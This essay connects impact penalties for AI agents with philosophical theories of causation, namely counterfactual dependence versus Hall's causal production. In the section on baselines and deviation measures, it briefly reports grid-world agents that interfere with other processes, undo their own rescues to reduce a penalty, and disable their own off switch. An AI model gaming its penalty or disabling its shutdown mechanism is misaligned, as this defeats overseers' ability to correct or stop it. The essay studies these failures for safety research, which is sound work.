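# Counterfactual dependence and causal production in measuring an AI agent's impact

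## Impact penalties and the baselines they compare against

An impact penalty reduces an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed the world. Designers use it to discourage side effects, meaning changes that the task did not call for, when they cannot list every such change beforehand. The penalty needs a rule for which changes are the agent's, and even simple accidents can leave that rule unclear. Suppose a household robot knocks a vase off a table while crossing a room to fetch a book. A moment later, the shelf above the table, which has a failing bracket, falls on the spot where the vase stood. Had the robot stayed still, the shelf would have smashed the vase.

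Whether the broken vase counts as part of the robot's impact depends on which of two relations is used to measure it. Counterfactual dependence relates an act to an outcome that would not have happened without the act. By this test, the breakage counts barely or not at all, because the falling shelf would have broken the vase a moment later anyway. Causal production relates an act to an outcome that the act helps to bring about through a connected process. By this test, the breakage does count, because the robot's arm hit the vase and the shelf landed on an empty table. Without the loose shelf, both relations would hold and there would be no need to choose between them.

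### The penalised reward

Impact penalties discourage change in general, even though many changes are harmless or welcome. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the idea by dividing what a designer wants into the task itself and everything in the surroundings that should stay the same while the agent works. Designers can usually describe the task, but they are much more likely to get the surroundings wrong, because a full description would have to cover anything that might happen. People have already arranged most rooms and factories to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for preferences that nobody wrote down.

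The agents in this literature act in steps. At step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, a complete description of the world at that moment. The agent picks an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. Training pushes the agent towards choosing the actions that earn the most reward over time. One available action is the noop, which means doing nothing and has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step.

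Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, build the penalty from two parts that a designer can choose separately. The baseline, written $s'_t$, is the state of the world with which the actual state is to be compared. The deviation measure $d$ is the formula for how far the actual state is from the baseline. At each step the agent then receives

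$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $\beta$ is a number that fixes the price of impact relative to the task.

They illustrate what $\beta$ does with a vase and an omelette. A robot on the shortest path from A to B would walk into a vase, and a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, so a flat ban on irreversible acts would rule out the omelette however much the robot's owner wanted it. A penalty scaled by $\beta$ lets the robot break something when the reward is large enough. Suppose each breakage adds 0.2 to the deviation, summed over the whole run, and $\beta$ is 10, so the penalty for each breakage is 2. The robot then does better to walk around the vase if the shortcut saves time worth 0.5 in reward, and to break the eggs if the omelette is worth 50.

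An agent is useless if its impact penalty is weighted too heavily. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) scaled the penalty so that an agent that finished its task netted $1 - \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. With $\lambda$ above 1, the agents never went to the goal.

### Three baselines

A timeline of events in the room with the shelf shows how the choice of baseline matters. The robot starts at step 0. At step 4, its arm has just tipped the vase off the table and the vase is in mid-air. At step 5, the vase is in pieces on the floor, and at step 6, the shelf is down.

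| | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | vase whole, in mid-air | vase broken | vase broken, shelf down |
| Starting-state baseline | vase whole | vase whole | vase whole |
| Initial inaction baseline | vase whole | vase whole | vase broken, shelf down |
| Stepwise inaction baseline | vase whole | vase broken | vase broken, shelf down |

For now, let the deviation be 1 if the vase is whole in either the actual world or the baseline but not both, and 0 otherwise.

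The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Here it gives a deviation of 1 from step 5 onwards, for as long as the robot runs. But a robot that sat still would get the same penalty from step 6, because of the shelf. An agent under this penalty therefore has a reason to prop up the shelf, and in general to stop processes that are not its own so that the world stays near the baseline. This is called interference, and it can be less welcome than propping up a shelf. Krakovna and colleagues tested for a harmful kind in a small grid world with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible. With the starting-state baseline, two of the three deviation measures they tried led the agent to knock the dish off the belt on its way to the goal.

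The initial inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Customers eat their sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by stopping them, and in the experiment it left the dish alone. Krakovna and colleagues define doing nothing as an unbroken run of noops, whereas Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had earlier proposed imagining that nobody ever switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues point out that the difference can matter, because a machine may affect its surroundings just by being there.

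The baseline need not be good, or even safe. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe it as what happens by default, and use it to filter out bad outcomes that the agent did not cause. In the room with the shelf, the filter also removes an outcome that the robot's own arm produced, since the deviation is 1 at step 5 but 0 from step 6 onwards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make a related comparison, counting an agent's performance as detrimental when it falls below the value people would have enjoyed had nobody deployed the agent.

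The initial inaction baseline has its own fault, which is that it can encourage an agent to undo its own effects so that the world returns to the baseline. This is called offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues showed it in a second grid world, where a conveyor belt carries a vase towards a fall and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. Under most of the penalties they tried with this baseline, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. These grid worlds are tiny and isolate one incentive at a time, so they are good evidence that the incentive exists but poor evidence of how strong it would be in a richer setting.

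As a remedy, Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the world as it would be now if the agent had replaced only its last action with doing nothing. The comparison branches off from the previous state rather than from step 0, so the penalty counts each change once, when the agent makes it. After the rescue, the baseline includes the vase safe beside the belt, so putting it back on the belt does not reduce the agent's penalty.

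In its simple form, this baseline misses delayed effects. At step 4 the vase is still whole in both the actual world and the baseline. At step 5 it is in pieces in both, because doing nothing at that step would not have saved a vase already in mid-air. The robot therefore receives no penalty, and the result would be the same if the shelf's bracket had held.

### Inaction rollouts

To detect delayed effects, designers add inaction rollouts, which are predictions of what follows from a state if the agent does nothing. At step 4 the software runs one rollout from the actual state, with the vase in the air, and another from the baseline state, with the vase on the table. If the bracket holds, the vase is broken from step 5 onwards in the actual rollout and stays whole in the baseline rollout, so the robot receives the penalty at step 4, before the vase breaks.

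With the shelf back in the scenario, the vase's state differs between the rollouts at step 5 but is the same from step 6 on. The robot's penalty depends on how the designer compares the rollouts. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, step 9 in their experiments, by which point the rollouts no longer differ. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step and give a difference $k$ steps ahead the weight $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor just below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the one-step difference counts for about 0.01, compared with 0.99 for the same bump in a room with a sound shelf.

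### Measuring the deviation

Real proposals need a measure that works without a list of the objects people care about, such as vases, and most of them compare what the agent could still do from the actual state with what it could do from the baseline. The basic quantity is the reachability $R(x;y)$ of a state $y$ from a state $x$. It is 1 if the agent is already at $y$, 0 if the agent can never get there, and otherwise decreases with the number of steps on the best route. A designer who does not care about the number of steps can drop this discount, and $R$ is then the probability of ever reaching $y$.

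The unreachability measure is $1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$, the difficulty of getting from the actual state $s_t$ back to the baseline state $s'_t$. But it reaches its maximum of 1 with the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

Relative reachability avoids this by averaging over all the possible states. Number them $x_1$ to $x_N$, and the measure is

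$$d_{RR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\big(0,\, R(s'_t; x_i) - R(s_t; x_i)\big).$$

For each state $x_i$, the formula subtracts the reachability of $x_i$ from the actual state from its reachability from the baseline, and counts the difference only if it is positive. Suppose a room has two vases, each whole or broken, and a robot that can stand on the left or the right, which gives eight possible states. If both vases are whole in the baseline, the robot can still reach all eight states from there, since it can break either vase. Breaking one vase puts four states permanently out of reach, so $d_{RR} = 4/8 = 0.5$. Breaking the second raises that to six states, so $d_{RR} = 0.75$. Unreachability is 1 in both cases. If both vases are also broken in the baseline, whatever broke them there, every state is equally reachable from the baseline and the actual state, so $d_{RR} = 0$.

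Turner and colleagues' attainable utility measures impact using goals instead of states. The designer picks a set of reward functions, computes for each one the most reward an agent could collect from the actual state and from the baseline, and averages the size of the difference. The rationale is that designers often get a reward wrong and correct it later, which helps only if the agent has not already destroyed what the corrected goal requires. The reward functions need not relate to what people want. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random, and in their grid worlds as few as five were enough to change the agent's behaviour.

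Relative reachability, as written above, is a truncated measure, which counts losses and ignores gains. Attainable utility, as Turner and colleagues define it, is an absolute measure, which counts changes in both directions. Krakovna and colleagues note that either measure can take either form. The choice matters most for an agent that can prevent its own shutdown. Disabling an off switch increases what the agent can do later, so a truncated penalty does not penalize it. In a grid world with such a switch and the initial inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the truncated versions of both measures and left it alone under the absolute versions. The drawback of the absolute form is that it also penalizes improvements, including rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt.

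### Asking what-if questions with equations

Both inaction baselines are answers to some form of the question "what if the agent had done nothing?", which structural-equation models can express precisely. Such a model consists of variables and the equations that relate them. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, divides the variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values the equations determine. A context is a setting of all the exogenous variables.

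Three endogenous variables will do for the vase. Let $A = 1$ if the robot's arm hits the vase, $F = 1$ if the shelf falls, and $B = 1$ if the vase is broken at step 6, with 0 for the opposite in each case. The context fixes $A$ and $F$, and the remaining equation is

$$B = \max(A, F),$$

so that either event is enough to break the vase. In the story, $A = 1$ and $F = 1$, which gives $B = 1$.

To find what would have happened if the robot had kept its arm still, we replace the equation for $A$ with $A = 0$, leave the other equations unchanged, and solve again. This operation is written $A \leftarrow 0$, and $[A \leftarrow 0]\,B = 1$ means that $B$ would be 1 if $A$ were set to 0. That statement is true here because $\max(0, 1) = 1$. In a context where the bracket holds, $F = 0$ and the same operation gives $B = 0$. Under the but-for test, which lawyers also use, the arm's movement counts as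 a cause of the breakage if setting $A$ to 0 changes $B$. Here, the movement passes the test only if the shelf stays up. The result also depends on when the outcome is measured. If $B$ stood for the vase's state at step 5, before the shelf lands, its equation would be $B = A$ and the arm's movement would pass in either context.

In the equations, setting a variable by hand can change the variables downstream of it but never those upstream. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) discusses this feature under the name "no backtracking". If someone had swapped the vase for an unbreakable one, so that $B \leftarrow 0$, it would not follow that the arm had missed or that the shelf had stayed on the wall.

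*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent's action as such a setting of variables, and a noop can be one of the values. If each of the agent's actions has its own variable, the initial inaction baseline is the solution of the equations with all of these variables set to noop, and the stepwise inaction baseline is the solution with only the latest one set to noop. In the vase model, however, $A$ and $F$ are interchangeable in the equation for $B$, even though in the room the arm hit the vase and the shelf hit the bare table.

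## Counterfactual dependence and the preemption cases it gets wrong

The vase model treats the arm and the shelf alike because the result of the but-for test depends only on whether the outcome would still have happened. Philosophers call the theory behind this test the simple counterfactual analysis of causation. David Hume hinted at it in the eighteenth century, when he described a cause as something without which the effect "never had existed", and Lewis (1973) developed it in detail in *Causation*. Lewis also saw that the simple analysis goes wrong when the actual cause has a preempted backup, meaning a process, such as the shelf falling, that would have brought about the outcome without the actual cause.

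### The simple analysis

Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), states the analysis exactly. An event $c$ is a cause of an event $e$ if and only if $c$ and $e$ are wholly distinct events, both occur, and $e$ would not have occurred if $c$ had not. With $O(c)$ for "$c$ occurs" and a boxed arrow for "if this were so, that would be so", the second and third conditions are

$$O(c), \qquad O(e), \qquad \neg O(c) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg O(e).$$

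The requirement that cause and effect be distinct events rules out merely logical connections. If someone had not spoken a sentence, they would not have spoken it loudly, but the speaking did not cause the loud speaking, because they are not two separate events.

Lewis and Hall both want a broad concept of cause. Lightning, oxygen and dry wood are all causes of a forest fire in this sense, although most people would mention only the lightning. The causes of the broken vase include its owner's decision to put it on the table. This breadth matters little for an impact penalty, because the penalty covers only the agent's own actions.

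### Evaluating the what-if

To decide what would have happened without $c$, Hall borrows a rule from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Under this rule, we change the state of the world at the moment $c$ occurred just enough to remove $c$, leaving everything else at that moment as it was. We then run the actual laws of nature forward and see whether $e$ still happens. For the robot, this means holding the arm still at the moment it would have hit the vase, while leaving the vase on the table and the bracket about to fail, so the shelf comes down on the vase a little later.

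Lewis gets much the same answers by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. On his account, "if $A$ were true, $C$ would be true" holds when some world with both $A$ and $C$ is more like the actual world than any world with $A$ but without $C$. The world most like ours where $c$ does not occur usually shares our history until just before $c$, then departs from it through a small violation of our laws of nature.

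Both methods exclude backtracking, which is reasoning from the absence of an event to a different past. In Lewis's example, low air pressure makes a barometer fall and later brings a storm. Someone who backtracks could argue that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure must have been high, so there would have been no storm. The barometer's fall would then count as a cause of the storm. Requiring causes to come before their effects would not prevent this, because the barometer falls before the storm. If we keep the past fixed, the pressure would still have been low, so a barometer that did not fall would have been faulty and the storm would have come anyway. Structural-equation models have the same restriction built in.

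### Early preemption and chains of dependence

*Advertisement for a Sketch of an Outline of a Proto-Theory of Causation* (Yablo 2000) describes two bowlers, Hit and Miss, who each roll a ball at the same pin. Hit's heavier ball knocks Miss's ball off course and then topples the pin. Hit's throw caused the pin to fall, but the fall does not depend on the throw, because without it Miss's ball would have toppled the pin. This is early preemption, in which the act that causes the outcome also interrupts the backup process before it is complete.

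Lewis's remedy is to look for an event between the cause and the effect. Let $c$ be Hit's throw, $d$ the motion of Hit's ball along the last metre of the lane, after the collision, and $e$ the fall of the pin.

- $e$ depends on $d$. By the time of $d$, Miss's ball is already off course, so if Hit's ball had not covered the last metre, the pin would have stayed up.
- $d$ depends on $c$. If Hit had not thrown, there would have been no ball of Hit's on the lane.

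Lewis calls a sequence of events a causal chain if each event depends on the one before it, and he defines a cause as any event from which such a chain leads to the effect. Hit's throw $c$ is therefore a cause of $e$, even though $e$ does not depend on $c$ directly. This solution works only because Lewis rules out backtracking. Otherwise one could argue that if $d$ had not happened, Hit could not have thrown, so Miss's ball would have arrived and $e$ would not depend on $d$.

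The accident with the vase is also a case of early preemption, since the arm knocks the vase out of the shelf's path before the vase breaks. If the vase had landed on a cushion, the shelf would have hit the bare table and the vase would have survived. The breakage therefore depends on the vase's impact with the hard floor, and that impact depends on the arm's movement. By Lewis's definition, the arm's movement is a cause of the breakage, although it fails the but-for test at step 6.

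A drawback of defining causation by chains of dependence is that chains can be joined end to end, so a cause of a cause is always a cause. Yablo repeats an example from the philosopher Hartry Field, in which somebody plants a bomb under a woman's chair. She notices it and leaves, and later a doctor finds her in good health. Her leaving depends on the bomb, and her good health depends on her leaving, so on this account whoever planted the bomb helped cause her good health. Yablo takes this as a reason to give up chains. Lewis accepts conclusions of this kind, and compares himself to a historian who traces events step by step without asking whether the result would have come about some other way.

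### Late preemption

Chains of dependence fail altogether if the backup is still running when the outcome occurs. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, each trying to shatter it first. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy throws a split second earlier. Her rock shatters the bottle, and Billy's flies through the space where it had been. Of the two throws, only Suzy's is a cause of the shattering.

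Suppose Suzy's rock takes one second to reach the bottle, and Billy's would get there a tenth of a second later. If we remove Suzy's throw, Billy's rock shatters the bottle. The same happens if we let her throw but remove her rock from the air after half a second, or when it is a centimetre from the glass. A causal chain needs a last link on which the shattering depends, and no event in the flight of Suzy's rock can serve as one. In the bowling alley, the collision had already prevented Miss's ball from knocking down the pin by the time the pin fell, but here only the shattering itself prevents Billy's rock from shattering the bottle.

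This is late preemption, in which the backup is stopped only because the outcome has already happened. Under both the simple analysis and the chains, neither throw is a cause. The shattering depends only on the two throws taken together. Hall points out that such cases are ordinary, since they require only two processes heading for the same result at slightly different speeds. The robot would have been in Suzy's position if it had crushed the vase in place an instant before the shelf landed there.

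### Counting differences in time and manner

Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered a tenth of a second later and into different pieces. The shattering therefore depends on her throw if the later one would have been a different event. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, accepts that a later event is sometimes a different one. The outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if nobody had hanged him, but he would have died a different death, so the hanging caused the one he actually died. It is less plausible that a delay of a tenth of a second makes a different shattering, because people usually allow that the same event could have happened at another time. Lewis himself postponed a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very event to take place.

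L. A. Paul's version of the repair avoids the question of when two events are the same. Paul proposes that $e$ depends on $c$ if, without $c$, $e$ would have happened later or not at all. Lewis extended this to any difference in the time or manner of $e$. The discounted rollouts of Krakovna and colleagues have a similar effect, since the robot receives a small penalty for breaking the vase one step early.

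The repair counts too many things as causes. Hall mentions a gust of wind that nudges Suzy's rock slightly off its path, which changes how the bottle breaks but is not a cause of the breaking. Lewis adds that a distant planet and Billy's rock both exert a gravitational pull on Suzy's rock. He replies that the differences these pulls make are negligible compared with the difference Suzy's throw makes. But if the rocks are nearly identical and the throws nearly simultaneous, removing her throw also makes very little difference.

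Lewis therefore began asking what would happen if the cause were varied, not only if it were removed. In his later theory, $c$ influences $e$ if a substantial range of slightly different versions of $c$ would have led to different versions of $e$. A cause is an event connected to its effect by a chain of influence. If Suzy's rock had been heavier, or if she had aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have broken differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. The theory also identifies the cause when nothing interrupts the backup. Suppose a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who obey the higher rank. The soldiers would have acted differently if the major had given a different order, but not if the sergeant had.

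Hall presents a case, devised by Stephen Yablo, that defeats every version of this repair. Billy now throws a Smart Rock, which has sensors, a computer and its own propulsion, and is programmed to make sure the bottle shatters exactly how and when it does. Suzy's throw is just right, so the Smart Rock never intervenes. Had her rock strayed at any point, the Smart Rock would have brought about the identical shattering. Removing or varying Suzy's throw makes no difference to how or when the bottle shatters, so the shattering neither depends on her throw nor is influenced by it, even though her rock broke the bottle. Hall concedes that the example is bizarre, but that is no reason to doubt that her throw was a cause. Any automatic system that corrects deviations from a target would hide causes in the same way, though less perfectly.

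The gust of wind is a weaker objection than the Smart Rock. In *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, McDonnell considers a similar case, in which a distant dog's bark makes a window vibrate imperceptibly as it breaks. McDonnell argues that philosophers who dismiss the bark as irrelevant set out to analyse a broad concept that includes every contribution, then reject a theory for including contributions that nobody cares about. This is a fair defence of the time-and-manner repair as an account of the broad concept, but it would be of little help to the designer of an impact penalty. A deviation measure fine enough to register how a vase breaks would also penalise the agent for every vibration it sends through the floor.

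### Ignoring the backup

Another way to restore dependence is to hold some of the actual facts fixed while removing the cause. Yablo (2002), in *De Facto Dependence*, observes that Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, nothing is left to break the bottle. The Smart Rock never touched the bottle either, so the same method restores dependence in that case.

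Deciding which facts may be held fixed is the hard part, because a bad choice creates dependence where there is no causation. If we hold fixed that the woman's chair explodes, her good health depends on the planting of the bomb, since noticing the bomb is what got her out of the chair. Yablo answers that the bomb meets only an artificial need, because her good health still requires everything it would have required without the bomb, and the bomb adds only a danger and the warning that averts it. In Yablo's definition, a fact that makes $e$ depend on $c$ establishes causation only if it is more natural than any fact that shows the need for $c$ to be artificial. The definition therefore depends heavily on the meaning of "natural", which Yablo deliberately leaves open.

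*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) continues this approach. It starts from late preemption and defines actual causation as the dependence that appears once the backup has been removed from a model of the situation. Structural equations make this idea precise. On all such accounts, one has to compare the world with and without the act and also know which processes ran to completion, information that a baseline does not include.

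### What dependence does well

The simple test is often the right one to use when deciding what to do. If Suzy wants the bottle to survive, she gains nothing by holding back her rock while Billy is about to throw his. Yablo quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who thinks the but-for test serves a practical purpose by making people watch for situations in which their actions could make a substantial difference. Pearl doubts that insisting on a chain of dependence is useful once the outcome no longer depends on the action. Lewis made a related point in 1973, that people control an outcome when it depends on what they do and what they do depends on which outcome they want.

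Dependence is also useful for explanation. In an example Hall discusses, heavy rain in April saves a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it on fire in June. Without the rain, there would have been no forest left to burn in June. A full explanation of why the forest was still there has to mention the rain, even though it sounds absurd to say that rain caused a fire.

The but-for test has no difficulty with absences. A lack of food can cause hunger, although it cannot push or strike anything. To apply the test, we only need to ask whether there would have been hunger if there had been food. The drawback is that the test counts a vast number of absences as causes. For example, the absence of nerve gas from the air is helping to keep everybody alive. Lewis accepts this absence as a cause, adding that many truths are not worth mentioning.

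Most philosophers in this debate accept that dependence between distinct events is enough for causation, even if it is not required. Jäger disagrees in *Counterfactual Dependence Is Not Sufficient for Causation*, arguing that synchronic laws, which connect states of affairs at a single time, would create dependence without causation. Hall keeps the simple analysis unrepaired, but as an account of only one kind of causation. On his view, Suzy's throw is a cause of another kind, causal production, which needs its own analysis.

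## Causal production

Hall arrives at this second concept by examining the assumptions behind repairs to the simple analysis. Linking steps of dependence into a chain works only if a cause of a cause is itself a cause. Suzy's throw seems to differ from Billy's because her rock travelled all the way to the glass, or because her throw and the flight of her rock would have been the same if Billy had stayed at home. Hall argues that each of these ideas, as a general thesis about causation, conflicts with the simple analysis's assumption that dependence is enough for causation.

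### Five theses about causation

Hall states five theses, for events $c$, $d$ and $e$ that actually occur.

- Transitivity: if $c$ helps to cause $d$, which in turn helps to cause $e$, then $c$ counts among the causes of $e$.
- Locality: a sequence of intermediate causes, without gaps in space or time, runs from each cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: what causes what within a process depends only on the laws of nature and on the process itself, and not on its surroundings.
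- Dependence: if $c$ and $e$ are wholly distinct and $e$ would not have occurred without $c$, then $c$ is a cause of $e$.
- Omissions: the failure of an event to occur can be a cause, and it can be an effect.

Intrinsicness needs a more careful statement, because "process" could mean any series of events. If somebody lights a fuse and a bomb then explodes, whether the lighting caused the explosion depends on whether that fuse led to that bomb. Hall therefore considers an event $e$ together with all its causes back to some earlier time. If an exact copy of this structure occurs under the same laws, the copies of the causes must be causes of the copy of $e$.

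### Why the theses conflict

The conflict appears in cases of double prevention, which means preventing something that would have prevented the outcome. Hall's main example is an escort pilot who shoots down a fighter that would have attacked a bomber. Hall also mentions collisions between balls, which have the same structure. Suppose a white ball is rolling towards a black one, and a red ball is about to cross its path and knock it aside. At the far end of the table, a green ball hits the red ball and sends it away, so the white ball hits the black one. The white ball would not have hit the black one if the green ball had not hit the red, so by Dependence the green ball's collision with the red is a cause of the white ball's collision with the black.

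If so, Locality is false, because nothing passes from the far end of the table to the white ball. One could try to fill the gap with absences, such as the absence of the red ball from each point on the route it would have taken. Hall answers that a chain of absences need not reach the outcome. For example, if the fighter had attacked, the bomber might have swerved, so the fighter's missing pursuit would lie along a route that the bomber never flew. The alternative is to accept that the green ball acts at a distance. But then even the laws of ordinary collisions would permit action at a distance, and little would distinguish laws that permit it from laws that do not.

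The conflict with Intrinsicness appears if there is a barrier across the table between the red ball and the white one, with a gate that somebody opens just in time for the red ball to pass. The white ball's success depends on the green ball's collision only because the gate is open. If the gate were shut, all the balls could move exactly as before, but the red ball would never have been a threat. Intrinsicness requires the same verdict in both situations on whether the green ball's collision caused the white ball's success, unless opening the gate was itself one of the causes. It would be absurd to count it as one, since it only exposed the white ball to danger.

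Transitivity leads to an implausible conclusion more quickly. Billy sees Suzy about to throw a rock at a window and runs to stop her, but he trips over a tree root and she breaks the window. If he had not tripped, he would have stopped her, and if he had not run, he would not have tripped. Dependence and Transitivity together imply that Billy helped to cause the breakage by setting out to prevent it. The example of the bomb under the chair led to a similar conclusion, which Lewis was willing to accept. Accepting such conclusions makes it possible to keep Transitivity, but it does not help to keep Locality or Intrinsicness.

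Omissions conflicts with the same theses. Absences have no clear location. If Hall is at home, it is unclear whether his failure to be in his office is located at home or in the office. Absences also have no character of their own, so whether one made a difference depends on what else was happening nearby. To show the conflict with Transitivity, Hall imagines that shooting down the fighter provokes its commanders into ordering an attack on the bomber, which only that fighter could have carried out. The shooting causes the fighter's absence, and the absence saves the bomber. By Transitivity, the shooting helped to save the bomber, although it only removed a danger it had created.

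Hall's solution is to keep all five theses and deny that they describe the same relation. Dependence and Omissions are true of counterfactual dependence, while Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness are true of production. Suzy's throw produces the shattering, although the shattering does not depend on it. The white ball's success depends on the green ball's collision, and the June forest fire depends on the April rain, but neither the collision nor the rain helps to produce the effect.

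### Finding the producers of an event

Hall is less confident about how to analyse production than about the need for the concept. His proposal applies only under deterministic laws, and it excludes backward causation and causation across a gap in time. It starts from the idea that an event's producers are whatever would have been just enough to bring it about.

Let $S$ be a set of events that all occur at a time $t$, and let $e$ be a later event. $S$ is sufficient for $e$ if the occurrence of $e$ follows from the laws of nature and the premise that all the events in $S$, and no others, occur at $t$. Hall and Paul (2013), in *Metaphysically Reductive Causation*, explain that "no others" is needed because a rock in flight does not by itself guarantee a broken bottle, since somebody might catch the rock. Any such interference would be a further event, so the premise rules it out. $S$ is minimally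 sufficient if it is sufficient and no proper subset of it is.

Suppose first that Suzy throws alone. Half a second later, her rock is in the air, the bottle is standing on its wall, and a dog is barking nearby. Hall counts standing conditions such as the presence of the bottle as events. If the rock's flight and the bottle's presence were the only events at that moment, the bottle would still shatter, but neither would be enough without the other. These two events therefore form the only minimally sufficient set, and Hall's first proposal is that they are the events at that moment that produce the shattering. Repeating the test for every moment back to the throw gives the whole history of how the shattering was produced.

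When Billy throws too, there are two minimally sufficient sets, one with Suzy's rock and the bottle, the other with Billy's rock and the bottle. The test then gives no verdict. Hall fills the gap with what he calls the blueprint strategy, which uses clear cases as patterns for messier ones:

1. Find a possible situation, under the same laws, in which the test does give a verdict. Here it is the one in which Billy stays at home.
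2. Check whether the series of events in that situation also occurs in the actual one. It does: Suzy throws, her rock crosses the gap, and it strikes the glass.
3. Apply the verdict to the actual events. By Intrinsicness, Suzy's throw produced the shattering, whatever Billy was doing.

The same steps do not make Billy a producer. When Suzy stays at home, the series ends with Billy's rock striking the glass, but in the actual situation his rock hits nothing. The account also handles the Smart Rock, which defeated the repairs based on time and manner. Suzy's rock does just what it would have done without a Smart Rock behind it, so the blueprint still fits.

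For the room with the failing bracket, the robot's blueprint is the same accident with a shelf that stays up. The arm hits the vase, which falls and breaks on the floor, and all of this also happens in the actual room. In the shelf's blueprint, the shelf lands on a vase, but in the actual room it lands on a bare table. Hall's analysis therefore distinguishes the arm from the shelf, which the equation $B = \max(A, F)$ could not do.

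Hall calls $c$ a proximate cause of $e$ if a blueprint connects them directly, and defines production as any chain of such connections. Production is therefore transitive by definition.

### Two corrections

Hall uses neuron diagrams to show two flaws in the first proposal. One is that the minimally sufficient set may omit a real producer. Suppose a safe opens when both bolts slide back. Ann's key moves the left bolt and would have moved the right one too if Ben had not moved it with his own key. Ann's turn of her key would have been enough to open the safe alone, so the set leaves out Ben's, even though he moved one of the bolts.

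The other flaw is that the set may include an event that did not help produce the effect. Suppose a spark lights a firework's fuse and also triggers a sprinkler, and somebody closes the water valve before the sprinkler can put out the fuse. The spark alone would not have been enough to set off the firework, so the minimally sufficient set at that moment contains both the spark and the closing of the valve. But closing the valve only stopped the sprinkler from preventing the firework, which is double prevention again.

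Hall detects both errors by comparing the sets for different moments. Let $t_0$ and $t_1$ be two times before $e$, with $t_0$ the earlier, and let $S_0$ and $S_1$ be the unique minimally sufficient sets for $e$ at those times. Each event $x$ in $S_1$ must also have a unique minimally sufficient set at $t_0$, written $M_0(x)$, and these sets together must make up $S_0$:

$$S_0 = \bigcup_{x \in S_1} M_0(x).$$

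In the firework example, only the burning fuse matters at $t_1$, and tracing it back leads to the spark but not to the valve. The equation fails, so this situation cannot serve as a blueprint. A situation with a firework and no sprinkler nearby can serve as one. In it, the spark is a producer and there is no valve.

The analysis also explains why production and dependence often go together. If Suzy's throw belongs to the only minimally sufficient set, the other events of that moment would not have been enough to break the bottle without it. Had she not thrown, the bottle would therefore have survived unless whatever happened instead also broke it. Hall gives an unusual case where this happens, in which Suzy's hand, had she not thrown, would have dropped to her side and brushed a switch that fires a catapult at the bottle.

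### Why absences are left out

An absence cannot be a producer on this account, because sufficiency requires that no events occur outside the set. If a set does not include a kiss in a certain doorway at noon, the requirement implies that nobody kisses there then. If the lack of a kiss were also an event outside the set, the requirement would rule that out too, so there would have to be a kiss. Hall avoids this contradiction by applying the requirement only to genuine events.

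To show that an absence cannot be produced, Hall adds the assumption that a world in which nothing happens will stay that way. The empty set of events is then sufficient for any absence, so no larger set can be minimally sufficient. Someone who catches a falling vase produces its coming to rest in their hands, but does not produce its failure to break, which only depends on the catch.

### One concept, two or many

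An obvious objection is that two concepts of causation are more than we need. Hall agrees that philosophers should look for a single concept first, but denies that this makes it more likely that there is only one. Similarly, someone who has lost their keys should search the tidy side of the room first because that is quicker, not because the keys are more likely to be there. Hall is also content to speak of two kinds of causation instead of two concepts, and compares the word "mother", which can refer to the woman who provides the egg, the one who bears the child or the one who brings it up.

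This flexibility helps with an objection from language. Corkum (2022), in *Is ‘cause’ ambiguous?*, points out that an ambiguous word should sound odd when a sentence uses both of its meanings, as in "she caught a bus and a cold". But it sounds normal to say that a storm and a failure to repair the roof caused the damage. Corkum concludes that "cause" is not ambiguous, and that anyone who believes in several kinds of causation must explain the word in another way. *Ambiguity and Zeugma* disputes this use of the test, arguing that ambiguous words often sound normal in such sentences. Even if Corkum is right about the word, there could still be two causal relations with different properties.

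In a dissertation, Abrams accepts that dependence and production are distinct but denies that dependence is a kind of causation. For Abrams, to cause something is to make it happen, and the productive causes together determine what depends on what. Abrams places dependence in the theory of explanation and holds that philosophers who confuse it with causation come to believe that omissions are causes. Hall had already granted that production seems to be the more central notion, since people readily call Suzy's throw a cause but disagree about whether the escort pilot is one.

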